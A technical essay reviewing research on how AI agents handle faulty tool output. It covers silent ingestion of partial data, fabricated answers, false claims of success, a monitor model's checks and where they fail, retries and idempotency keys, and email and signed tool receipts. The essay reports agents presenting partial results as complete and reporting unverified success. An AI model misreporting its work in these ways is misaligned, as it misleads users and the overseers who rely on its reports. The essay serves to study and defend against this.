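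Kaynar and colleagues conclude that fabrication depends more on the type of fault than on the model. By their calculation, the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so most of the variation has other causes. Stronger evidence for their conclusion is that every model fabricated most often when given partial results. Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of those runs, about five times its overall rate.

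### A total from half the rows

In one run, the agent had to report a company's total revenue. The tool returned only half of the rows, without an error. Their sum was $32,000, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750, so the agent's figure left out about a third of the revenue.

The agent added correctly and invented no numbers, but nothing in the tool's reply supported its phrase "across all rows". *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls this pattern "silent amplification", in which a fairly harmless limitation in a tool becomes a serious error when an agent treats partial output as complete.

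An independent row count would have exposed the problem. If the count had shown 40 rows, for instance, and the agent had received only 20, it would have had reason not to report a total. The testbed's faults target particular calls, so counting the lines with a different tool would probably have worked.

Truncation isn't always this dangerous. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, it led to dishonest reports in only 3.5% of cases under their main prompt, compared with 45.3% for redacted values. Their tools cut the reply off before the one value the user had asked for, so the gap was detectable. Missing rows in a sales table are easier to overlook because the remaining rows can still be added up to a total.

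### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues argue that most fabrication starts when an agent first receives faulty data, rather than after repeated failures, when it is running out of steps and still has no answer. The agent accepts the data and builds on it without retrying or mentioning a problem. They call this silent ingestion.

The first piece of evidence is how often agents retried a visibly failed call in runs with persistent faults. Agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, while those that retried three or more times fabricated in 7.0% and failed honestly in 82.2%. But a partial result isn't a visible failure, so repeating the call after one doesn't count as a retry. Runs with partial results therefore tend to fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate, whatever effect retrying itself has.

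The researchers also counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or garbled data. In 554 of 609 runs (91%), the agents repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. This is consistent with silent ingestion, but an agent that noticed the problem and switched to another source would also rarely repeat the call. The remaining 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

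A further experiment is more convincing because it changed only what the broken call returned. Agents fabricated information in 35.2% of runs when the call returned a misleading partial result, about 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a plain statement that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with the plain statement, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

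The share of correct answers rose from 42.0% with the partial result to 60.5% with the denial, while honest failures stayed at about 23%. A clear denial apparently helped agents mainly by prompting them to look for the second route, which they had no reason to do while they trusted the first.

### The monitor's four checks

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) supported by ordinary code. Once an error has appeared in a run, the monitor reviews each further step and can give the agent advice up to five times. It also puts the final answer through four checks:

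1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
2. **Surface.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
3. **Recompute.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. This runs before the first check can reject anything, because a correctly calculated total may not appear in any tool output.
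4. **Drift.** In the remaining cases, a model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. An early version of the check only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones.

With the full monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, so the share of stated results that were wrong fell from about 28% to 16%. Without the fourth check, correct recovery was 54.7% and fabrication was 13.4%. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model's advice along the way, which helped agents find the answer, rather than from the final checks. Claude Haiku gained least, with fabrication falling 6.9 points but correct recovery also falling 5.7 points.

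When tools returned partial results, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. In the revenue example, the tool had returned no error, so the step-by-step review would never have started. The third check would add up the rows the agent had received, get $32,000 again, and match the agent's answer. The answer would also pass the other checks because it states a value and addresses the right question.

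### Written reasoning and the honesty prompt

When the agents chose each action directly, without writing out their reasoning, correct recovery stayed at 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial results. Writing out its reasoning seems to give an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete and say so.

In another test, an instruction to report unavailable data and never fabricate a value lowered the fabrication rate to 13.7% overall and from 15% to 6% after refused permissions. When the tools returned partial results, the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats partial results as complete doesn't identify its answer as fabricated, so the instruction gives it no reason to change that answer.

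Sethi and colleagues got a much larger effect from a more specific instruction. They required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and listed what counted as a failure, including empty and redacted values. Dishonest reports fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. With two other instructions, which told the model to check the tool's reply but gave it no explicit way to report a failure, 4.51% and 6.54% of reports were dishonest. Even the best instruction probably can't help when the reply contains no sign of failure for the model to recognize.

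### Loud and quiet faults in other studies

A fault is loud if the tool returns an explicit error and quiet if the reply looks normal. Models trust the results of quiet faults too much. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a calculator that silently returned wrong results, and found that they could learn to doubt it when the prompt prepared them for errors.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents notice tool faults in the middle of a longer task. Across 1,920 trials with six models, agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time and a plausible but wrong value 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so some of that 58.8% may be unrelated to the fault. Telling two of the models to check each result made no difference.

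Kraishan also found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, which seems to conflict with the benefit of written reasoning in RetryRealistic. But RetryRealistic compared the same agents with and without written reasoning, while two of Kraishan's three pairs were separately trained models. In the third pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed faults 6.2 points less often with extended thinking than without it, though that result was less robust. Kraishan also counted only faults that the agent mentioned, so a reasoning model that spotted a fault without mentioning it would count as having missed it.

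Newer models can do much better on quiet faults when warned that tools may fail. *When Tools Fail* (2026), by Zhu, Ma and colleagues, tested agents with and without such a warning in the prompt. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked but only about 6% when they had quiet faults. The warning raised its completion rate on tasks with quiet faults to 25–28%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 7–9% to 34–43%. Unlike the honesty prompt in RetryRealistic, this prompt gave the models a reason to suspect the data.

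Some quiet faults produce replies that look normal. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found quiet faults in 11 of 15 public research databases. Many of the databases ignored a misnamed search filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large. When the researchers built similar faults into a test service, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of runs.

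Their harness detects an ignored filter by sending extra queries. If N is the number of matching records, a working database must satisfy

N(human and liver) + N(human and not liver) = N(human).

Suppose the database holds 120 human samples, 30 of them from the liver. A working service returns 30 for the liver samples and 90 for the rest, which add up to 120. A service that ignores the tissue filter returns 120 both times, which adds up to 240. The harness can detect the error without knowing the right count.

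Detecting the fault did not always prevent wrong answers, however. Seven open models gave wrong answers in 70.1% of runs when this check warned them, compared with 74.0% without the warning. When the harness withheld the suspect number, the rate fell to 1.7%, mostly because agents then reported that they couldn't determine the count. The warning had a larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, but two other GPT-5.6 models still gave wrong answers in more than half of the runs after a warning.

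### When a tool falsely reports an action

RetryRealistic mostly tests retrieval. It has a tool for writing files, but the judge graded the final answer. An answer that said only that the results were in a file counted as stating no result, which makes it an honest failure under the study's definitions, even if the file is empty.

The monitor would also miss a false report from the tool, because it compares the agent's answer with what the tools returned. Suppose a mail tool returns "sent to orders@supplier.example at 10:42" for an email that the platform has discarded, and the agent repeats this to its user. The answer would pass because the address and time appear in the tool output, there is nothing to recalculate, and the answer is on topic.

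The closest test of this is in *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which ran 156 command-line commands that ask for confirmation before they act. It ran them with their input closed, as agent harnesses often do, so the question got no reply. Eighteen of the commands (11.5%) skipped the action but still returned the code for success. One was "docker system prune", which is supposed to delete unused data but deleted nothing.

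Five older models then attempted 15 tasks in which a program's unanswered question got in the way. With the input closed, the agents falsely claimed success in 34 of 225 runs. When the harness kept the input open, stopped the waiting program and told the agent what it had been waiting for, there were 9 false claims. When it did the same but gave the agent only a one-line notice, there were 20. The same models therefore reported more accurately when they had better information about the program. But the harness could get this information only because the program ran on a machine it controlled. It couldn't inspect a mail provider's servers in the same way.

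*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated graders catch a write that never took effect. In recorded runs where a tool had reported a value, the researchers deleted that value from the final data and asked the graders whether it was there. Each grader's score was its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate on unaltered copies. Two graders with the full record of tool calls scored −0.10 and −0.20, slightly worse than guessing, although one of them could also have inspected the final data. The researchers' own system, Sauron, which checks the record against the data, scored 1.00.

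A sent message may leave no data for a grader to check. Sanayei and colleagues' instructions for sorting their grading criteria give "message sent" as an example of an action that leaves no trace in the final state. The recipient's mailbox would contain the evidence, but the sender's grader usually can't open it.

### What this suggests about dropped messages

None of these experiments used a platform that accepts messages and then discards them, so any conclusion about such platforms is an inference. Agents handled obvious faults much better than subtle ones, and a false "sent" is harder to detect than most of the faults in these studies. A truncated table may end abruptly and a corrupted number may look implausible, but a false "sent" can be identical to a true one. Agents would therefore probably report almost every dropped message as sent unless they checked somewhere else. Written reasoning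 and honesty prompts would help little, because the reply contains no sign of the failure.

The percentages apply only to the settings in which they were measured. How often agents misreport whether an email was sent, for example, depends on how many messages a platform drops and how often its agents check, so the 38.3% for partial results is not an estimate of that rate.

The same reasoning suggests that agents would report more honestly if platforms returned an error whenever they dropped a message. Agents might also complete more tasks, as they did in RetryRealistic when a denial replaced misleading data. An agent that knows an email was blocked can try another address or ask its user to phone. Even a platform that doesn't tell strangers when it drops their messages could return such errors to its own customers, as Nylas does.

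A platform that doesn't yet know whether a message will arrive could return "accepted, delivery not confirmed" instead of "sent", so the agent could pass that uncertainty on to its user. Not every agent would, since in RetryRealistic even a refused permission led to fabrication in 15.3% of runs.

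## Checking the outcome before trying again

When a tool call times out, an agent has to decide whether to try again. Giving up leaves the job undone if the platform never carried out the action, but trying again may charge a customer twice if it did. Mansoor and colleagues propose putting a wrapper of ordinary code between the model and its tools to check the outside system before repeating an action. In their tests this prevented most duplicate actions, but the published algorithm would still count an action as successful if the platform had silently dropped it.

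### Four failure modes

The wrapper is meant for four now familiar mismatches between the reply and the state of the outside system:

| Failure mode | What happens | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The server starts or finishes the action, but its reply does not arrive in time | The agent repeats an action that worked |
| Delayed visibility | The action works, but a query reads data that does not show it yet | The agent concludes that the action failed |
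| Partial success | Only some of the effects occur, perhaps with a reply of HTTP 200 | The agent treats the whole job as done |
| Stale conflict | Another process changes the data after the agent reads it, so the action fails | The agent repeats a request based on old data |

Misleading errors also occur outside simulations. In November 2025, a developer reported on Microsoft's help forum that Microsoft's email interface sometimes returned errors such as "UnknownError" for messages it had sent (IT development, 2025). The developer's program treated each error as a failure and stopped.

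In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added a similar error to AppWorld tasks. A write returned HTTP 500 whether or not it had taken effect, so an agent could only find out by checking. Of the 16 models tested, the weaker ones failed an average of 34% of the tasks they had passed without the error.

### How the wrapper works

A developer first has to write a postcondition C(S′) for each action, such as the earlier test that an invoice row exists with the right number and amount. A verifier tests the postcondition by reading the outside system, and returns true, false or unknown. It should return unknown when the evidence is inconclusive, for instance because the query may have reached an out-of-date copy. The verifier changes nothing, so the wrapper can run it as often as needed.

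Each request also carries an idempotency key,

k = hash(agent, type of action, payload, time bucket),

where the payload is the content of the request and the time bucket is the current time rounded to some interval.

Given an action, its verifier, a key and a maximum number of retries N, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Send the request with the key.
2. Read the response. If it reports success, return success. If it reports a definite failure, return failure.
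3. If the response is ambiguous, as after a timeout, wait and then run the verifier.
4. If the verifier returns true, return success. If it returns unknown, go back to step 2. If it returns false, send the request again with the same key and go back to step 2.
5. After N passes through steps 2 to 4, return failure.

### A welcome message that times out

In one of the two test tasks, the agent must create a customer record, set the customer's status to active, and send exactly one welcome message. Suppose the first two steps work and the mail service sends the message, but the service's reply to the agent gets lost.

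Without the wrapper, the agent sees a timeout and calls the tool again. The service sends a second message and replies "sent". The agent reports that it has welcomed the customer, who now has two copies.

With the wrapper, the code waits and then searches the service's message log. It finds one welcome message to this customer and returns success without sending another. If the log contained no message, the wrapper would resend the request with the same key. The service could then recognize the two requests as duplicates even if the first arrived late.

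This works only if the verifier checks for the message. The postcondition printed for this task tests whether the customer's status is "activate" and whether an activation time exists. Both can be true before the agent sends anything. If the wrapper used this test after a message timed out, it would return success even if the message had never been sent.

Requiring exactly one welcome message would be better for grading the task, but if the customer had already received two, the verifier would return false and the wrapper would send a third. The wrapper should retry only if the message is missing, and a separate test should report duplicates.

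### Results with and without the wrapper

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and simulated tools. They ran 300 episodes, 25 for each combination of two tasks, three fault levels and two methods. The probability of a timeout rose from 5% at the low fault level to 20% at the medium and 35% at the high, and the other three faults also became more common.

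| Task and fault level | Success, retry only | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, retry only | Duplicates, wrapper | p-value for duplicates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
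| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The wrapper reduced duplicates in every setting. The paper calls all the reductions significant, but two of the six p-values are above the usual 0.05 threshold. The comparison also favors the wrapper, because under the other method the model was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The results therefore don't show how much the wrapper would help a model that was allowed to check before retrying.

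The success rates are harder to interpret because every customer run with the wrapper succeeded at the high fault level, even though 20% of them had duplicates and the task required exactly one message. Either the duplicates affected other steps, or the grader ignored extra messages, as the printed postcondition does.

A separate test of the customer task compared the full wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. The retry-only agent succeeded in about 58% of runs, the full wrapper in 72%, and the version without retries in 80%. Their duplicate rates were about 42%, 28% and 20%. Checking helped more than retrying. But the success and duplicate rates add up to 100% for each version, so a run apparently counted as a success exactly when it had no duplicates. If so, leaving work undone might not have counted as a failure, which would favor the version that never retries.

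### Errors in the printed algorithm

The algorithm runs the verifier only after an ambiguous response. If the mail service replies "sent" but discards the message, step 2 returns success and the wrapper never checks the log. The wrapper would also miss a partial success that returns HTTP 200, even though the paper lists this among the failures it addresses. The experiment didn't test silent drops, where a tool reports complete success but does nothing.

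The algorithm can also report a failure when the action has worked. In the experiment, N was 1, so the wrapper had a single pass. If the first request times out without taking effect, the verifier returns false and the wrapper sends the request again. Even if the message goes out this time, the wrapper returns failure, because it has used its pass and does not read the second response. It also returns failure if the verifier returns unknown on that pass. The experiment's wrapper did not show the model ambiguous states, so the model would have no way to tell these cases from a real failure.

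A model that receives "failure" may call the tool again. The wrapper uses one key throughout a single call but recomputes it for each new call. With five-minute time buckets, calls 30 seconds apart have a 10% chance of falling into different buckets and getting different keys. The server would then treat them as unrelated requests and send two messages. The key also changes if the model rewrites the message slightly, because the payload is part of the hash.

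The formula can also cause the opposite error, blocking an intended payment. If a user wants to make two identical $20 payments within five minutes, both get the same key. The server treats the second as a repeat, returns the first result, and moves no more money.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, recommends a random identifier instead. The harness could generate one for each intended action, save it before the first attempt, and reuse it for every retry. Fixing the false failure requires one more read-back after the last retry and a third possible result, "unknown".

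### Requests still in flight

Even a correct check can't show whether to retry if the first request is still on its way. Li (2026) tested this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* with six simulated services, including billing and email, and a ledger of every effect. When an action worked but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked first. Li had told the models to do everything exactly once, and duplicates were more common without that instruction.

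Li also tested four models with a wrapper based on the one by Mansoor and colleagues. It made almost no difference to three of them. The weakest model, mai-code-1.1-flash, performed every action exactly once in 62% of runs with faults, up from 59% without the wrapper.

When the original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of cases. They checked before the request had taken effect, found no result, and sent it again.

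Li proves that better checking can't remove this problem. Suppose an action doesn't support idempotency keys and its request times out. Compare two situations, one where the request is lost for good and another where it will take effect after a delay δ:

1. Until the effect becomes visible, every query returns the same result in both situations.
2. To finish the job in the first situation, the agent must eventually send the request again, say within time T.
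3. If the delay is longer than T plus the time an effect takes to become visible, the agent has seen exactly the same evidence in the second situation. It therefore sends the request again there too.
4. The original request then takes effect as well, producing a duplicate.

An agent can avoid this by waiting if it knows the longest time a request can remain in flight. Li measured how much time waiting takes, first with a fixed delay of 90 seconds and then with a delay that varied from 40 seconds to two hours. The times below are simulated minutes per episode.

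| Method | Duplicates, fixed delay | Time | Duplicates, varying delay | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent alone | 61% | 2.9 | 66% | 2.8 |
| Wait 60 seconds, then check | 57% | 3.2 | 58% | 2.9 |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 1% | 6.2 | 33% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | not tested | 16% | 49.9 |
| Idempotency keys on every write | 9% | 0.9 | 8% | 0.9 |

Waiting works well for a short, known delay. If delays vary widely, idempotency keys are much faster and prevent more duplicates.

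*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence rules out both an existing effect and a later one. An ordinary "not found" rules out neither, because the request may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded without showing up yet. In the last two cases, an unprotected retry creates a duplicate.

### What idempotency keys can and cannot repair

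Keys work only if the server supports them, and agents usually use them when it does. When every write accepted a key, agents in Li's experiment attached one in 98% of runs with faults. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. The duplicates that still occurred came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when retrying, for example by adding "-retry1".

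*UndoBench* (2026) found a similarly large effect. Adding server-side duplicate suppression to all 12 test workflows raised the rate of successful recovery from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates in 960 trials.

Having the harness manage the key is safer than leaving it to the model. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and an invalid one. Luna recovered with the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when they labeled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when they labeled it "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the valid key every time.

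An idempotency key prevents a second effect but doesn't establish whether the first one occurred. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted an agent's software at chosen points and recorded what happened in a test database. With keys, a saved log and a check after each crash, the software produced no repeated effects in 200 trials, compared with 117 for simpler versions. Without the check, it still produced no duplicates, but it could not determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes that followed a completed action. The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the least protected one.

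Keys can also make a silent drop harder to repair. Jena and Dalal specify that a server receiving a repeated request should return the result of the original one. Suppose a platform records "sent" under a key and then discards the email. If the agent notices the loss and retries with the same key, the platform will probably return the saved "sent" and again deliver nothing. The agent would need a new key, which would not prevent a duplicate if the first email arrives after all.

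Jena and Dalal allow servers to delete keys after a published period, and a retry after that may count as a new request. They also warn that a client can't assume a server will honor a key unless the server's documentation says so.

### Reading back after every consequential write

The wrapper can catch some silent drops if it runs the verifier after a "success" response too. A read-back isn't worth the trouble for every draft or temporary note, but it is for payments, deletions and messages that other people depend on. A repaired version could work like this:

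1. Generate a random key and save it with the request and the postcondition.
2. Send the request. If the response is a definite refusal, return failure.
3. Otherwise, wait for the system's usual update delay and read back, whether the response was ambiguous or reported success.
4. If the effect is there, return success. If the result is unknown, keep checking until a deadline.
5. If the effect is missing after an ambiguous response, resend with the same key where the server supports it, then read back again.
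6. If the effect is missing after a reported success, tell the user, and resend with a new key only if a duplicate would be harmless or the first attempt can no longer take effect.
7. If the deadline passes without an answer, return "unknown".

Other developers have built parts of this. *Resilient Write* (2026) describes a system for saving files, prompted by a coding agent's write being rejected without any signal. The system writes to a temporary file, verifies it, and only then gives it the intended name.

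In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested read-backs on the code-hosting site GitHub. After each change to an issue, their software fetched the issue again and compared its title, text, status, labels and assignees with the expected values. It confirmed all 40 normal changes and stopped in all 40 cases where it couldn't read the issue. It also detected all 40 cases in which someone had altered the title, but it couldn't establish who had done so.

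A read-back adds at least one call per write. Code can make that call without running the model again, and with a local database it may take very little time. Zhang and colleagues' full checking procedure, which also compared effects before saving them, added about one millisecond to a typical local task. Remote systems can be much slower. In Li's simulated mail service, search results lag by two minutes, so an agent that sent ten emails and waited to check each one would wait 20 minutes in total. Checking all ten together would take about two minutes, but this works only if no later step depends on an earlier one.

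False alarms may be a bigger problem. Suppose an agent makes 20 successful writes, and each read-back has a 1% chance of wrongly showing the effect as missing. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the agent automatically resends after each false alarm, adding the check causes duplicate writes.

Slow updates can cause false alarms. Dip and colleagues list "a read returns the write" among the rules that any correct system should satisfy, though they didn't test it. A healthy system in which writes take time to show up in reads breaks this rule for a while after every write. In Li's study, agents that checked after a lost reply and then tried again duplicated the action in 13.4% of cases when reads were delayed and 0.8% when reads were always current.

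Agents can do better with no read-back than with a misleading one. In the same study, the strongest models duplicated 13% of writes they had no way to check, compared with about 30% of non-idempotent writes they could check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. When a search found nothing, agents often trusted that result.

A read-back can also pass and then become out of date. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) describes a file write that stalled after opening the file. The retry wrote the file correctly, so a check at that moment would have passed. The stalled attempt then resumed, emptied the file, and rewrote the content. Another program reading the file between those two steps would have found it empty. An agent can avoid this by waiting for the first attempt to end before accepting the retry, if it can observe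 that the attempt has ended.

The read-back also has to cover the right data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid, which causes the database to create a notification that nobody approved. The invoice row looks correct, so a check of that row alone would miss the notification.

Some of these checks are unnecessary if the platform specifies exactly what its response means. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, distinguish a response that confirms that an attempt has finished from one that confirms only that the system received the request. They also tested software that recommends whether to check, wait, retry or hand the task over. With its recommendations, two models verifiably completed 30 of 58 tasks, compared with 9 when they received only the evidence.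 The software had advance information about all the possible delays and outcomes, which an agent using an ordinary mail service would not have.

### Testing whether the recipient got a message

An agent can use a read-back to check whether an action had its intended result only if a record it can read shows whether that result occurred. For a database entry, that record is usually the entry itself. For a message, the agent can normally read the sender's records but not the recipient's mailbox.

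When an email is sent through Microsoft's interface, the sender's records may reveal little about whether it was delivered. According to Microsoft, Outlook first saves a draft in the sender's mailbox and returns "202 Accepted", and most of the sending process happens afterwards. Microsoft also states on the function's reference page that this response doesn't mean processing has finished. The service saves a copy in Sent Items by default, but as with any Sent folder, the copy doesn't show whether the message reached the recipient.

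A developer can choose among several postconditions, depending on what the agent can read:

| Postcondition | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The Sent folder contains one copy | The sender's system recorded the message | Whether the message reached the recipient's server |
| The recipient's server accepted the message | It reached that server | Whether the server discarded or filtered it |
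| A test mailbox at the same provider received a copy | The sender's setup works for at least one mailbox there | Whether the recipient's own filters blocked it |
| The recipient's mailbox contains the message | It was delivered to that mailbox | Whether anyone read it |
| The recipient entered a code found only in the message | Someone with access to the message used it | Who used it, and whether they read the rest |

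Searching the recipient's mailbox or asking the recipient for a code from the message comes much closer to checking what users usually mean by "they got it". But an agent can search the mailbox only if it has permission to read it. A code works for a welcome message that asks the customer to activate an account, but it would be odd in most business emails.

For a postcondition such as "the supplier received the contract", a verifier should return true if the supplier replies about the contract's contents and usually false if the message bounces. If neither happens, it should return unknown. The printed algorithm would eventually treat that unknown as a failure, and the agent might send the contract again. The agent would be more accurate if it told its user that the mail service accepted the contract at 10:42 and that the supplier has not yet replied.

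## What a delivery receipt proves

An agent that can't search the supplier's mailbox may still get a receipt, which is a system's record that it accepted, delivered or performed something. Email has had standard receipts for decades, EU law gives special weight to receipts from certain delivery services, and developers have recently proposed signed receipts for agents' tool calls. How much a receipt proves depends on who issued it, exactly what it records, and what would have to happen for it to be false.

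### Delivery notices in email

By default, mail servers notify the sender only when delivery fails. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Service Extension for Delivery Status Notifications (DSNs)* (Moore, 2003) specifies an extension that lets a sender request notice of successful delivery. The sending program adds "NOTIFY=SUCCESS" to a recipient's address, and each server that supports the extension passes the request on to the next. The server that puts the message in the mailbox must return a notice marked "delivered".

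"Delivered" means only that the recipient's mail program can now fetch the message, whether or not it has. For a mailing list, it means the list's software has received the message, even if the software then does not distribute it.

If the next server on the route doesn't support the extension, the request stops there. The last server that does support it issues a notice marked "relayed" once the next server has accepted the recipient's address. The agent therefore learns little more from "relayed" than it did from the acknowledgment. If AgentMail's server didn't support the extension, the sending service would report the order from buyer.example as "relayed" and AgentMail would still discard it.

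Even an accurate "delivered" notice can mislead the sender when the recipient forwards mail to a private address. *An Extensible Message Format for Delivery Status Notifications* (Moore and Vaudreuil, 2003) allows a server to keep that address secret by reporting the message as delivered and then resending it with notices turned off. If the resent message fails to arrive, the sender has a "delivered" notice for a message that the recipient never received.

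A "failed" notice can also be wrong. If a server accepts a message but the connection drops before its reply gets back, the sending server tries again, which creates a second copy. If one copy arrives and the other fails, the sender may get a failure notice for a message that is already in the mailbox. An agent that resends the message because of that notice creates a duplicate.

These notices are ordinary emails, and Moore and Vaudreuil warn that they are as easy to forge as any other email. An agent can make forgery harder by attaching a long random identifier to the transaction, which servers that support this feature copy into their notices. A stranger couldn't guess the identifier, but a server on the route would know it and could still report a delivery that never happened.

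Many messages produce no success notice, because the sender didn't ask for one or a server along the way didn't support the request. Site operators may also withhold notices to hide forwarding addresses or to avoid confirming to spammers which addresses exist.

### Read receipts

A read receipt comes from the recipient's mail program instead of a server. The sender requests one in the message's header, but *Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017) lets the program silently ignore the request. It recommends asking for the user's consent and not sending receipts by default, since a receipt reveals when someone reads their mail.

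Agents may have particular trouble getting read receipts. A mail program must not send one automatically if the address it would go to differs from the message's return address. Sending services often use their own return address to collect bounces, in which case an agent's request would need the recipient's explicit approval.

A receipt marked "displayed" means the program showed the message to someone using the mailbox, but it doesn't guarantee that they read or understood it. "Processed" means software handled the message without displaying it, and there may be no human user. This label would often be accurate when the recipient is another agent. The receipt also has a field for whether a person or a program acted, but to protect privacy, the standard allows software to report an automatic action as manual.

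Few people return read receipts, so not getting one is very weak evidence that an email was dropped. Suppose, as before, that a platform drops 5% of emails and that one in ten people who receive an email returns a receipt. If no receipt arrives, the agent should put the chance that the email was dropped at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 5.5%.

### Registered delivery under EU law

Registered delivery services address forgery and identity much more directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, covers services that transmit data electronically and provide evidence of how the data was handled. A service is called "qualified" if it meets stricter requirements under official supervision.

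Article 43, *Legal effect of an electronic registered delivery service*, gives all registered delivery services a basic protection: a court can't reject their evidence solely because it is electronic or the service isn't qualified. For a qualified service, the law also presumes that:

- the data is intact;
- the identified sender sent it;
- the identified addressee received it;
- the dates and times of sending and receipt are accurate.

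A presumption normally means a court accepts these points unless the other side disproves them. If a supplier denied receiving a contract, it would have to challenge the record, whereas with an ordinary email the buyer would have to prove delivery.

The evidence behind these presumptions is also stronger. Article 44, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Requirements for qualified electronic registered delivery services*, requires the provider to identify the addressee before delivering the data and to secure sending and receipt with its own electronic signature or seal. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1944* sets out one way to comply. The provider can check the recipient's identity in person, for example, or through a high-assurance electronic ID. It must issue evidence of delivery events, archive that evidence or digests of it, and keep its signing key in a certified device.

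A false receipt from such a service would require a serious error or dishonesty by the provider, a stolen key, or an impostor who passed the identity check. But even a true receipt doesn't show that the supplier read the contract. An agent should also check which event the evidence describes, because a record that the provider accepted a document for sending doesn't prove that the addressee received it.

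Under the Commission's rules, a sender can automate sending by registering a certificate that its software uses to log in. A company's agent could probably use such a service, with the company as the identified sender. The main obstacle is that the recipient must also identify itself, which most suppliers won't do for a routine order.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

The recent proposals for agents try to produce a receipt for every tool call. In many of them, the software that runs the agent issues the receipt. One example is NabaOS, which Basu (2026) describes in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. It is meant to catch agents that invent tool calls or misstate results, and works as follows:

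1. The user makes a request, such as "check my email for messages from Alice".
2. The runtime, or harness, runs the email search. It creates a receipt with the tool's name, hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the input and output, the number of results, some key facts and the time. It then computes an authentication code for the receipt with a secret key that the model can't access.
3. The runtime gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier.
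4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as, for example, direct tool output or an inference, citing the receipt that supports it.
5. A checking program looks up each receipt, verifies its code, and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.
6. The user sees the answer with a trust label, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. NabaOS detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It raised false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response.

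The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the detection rates for the six types of error, which were equally common, average only 87%. Oddly, 5.8% of invented calls went undetected, even though looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. Real errors may also be less clear-cut than planted ones.

Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate the receipt, but the authentication code, as printed, covers only the identifier, tool name, two hashes and time. Someone who can edit stored receipts could therefore change the count without invalidating the code, although comparing the count with the original output would expose the change. Computing the code over every field would fix this.

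NabaOS would catch an agent that reported sending an email without calling the mail tool. But like the monitor in RetryRealistic, it would accept a false "sent" from the tool, and Basu acknowledges that a wrong tool output still gets a valid receipt. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) proposes receipts with separate fields for whether a call ran and whether it succeeded. This helps with visible errors, but if the email were silently dropped, both fields would probably be marked yes.

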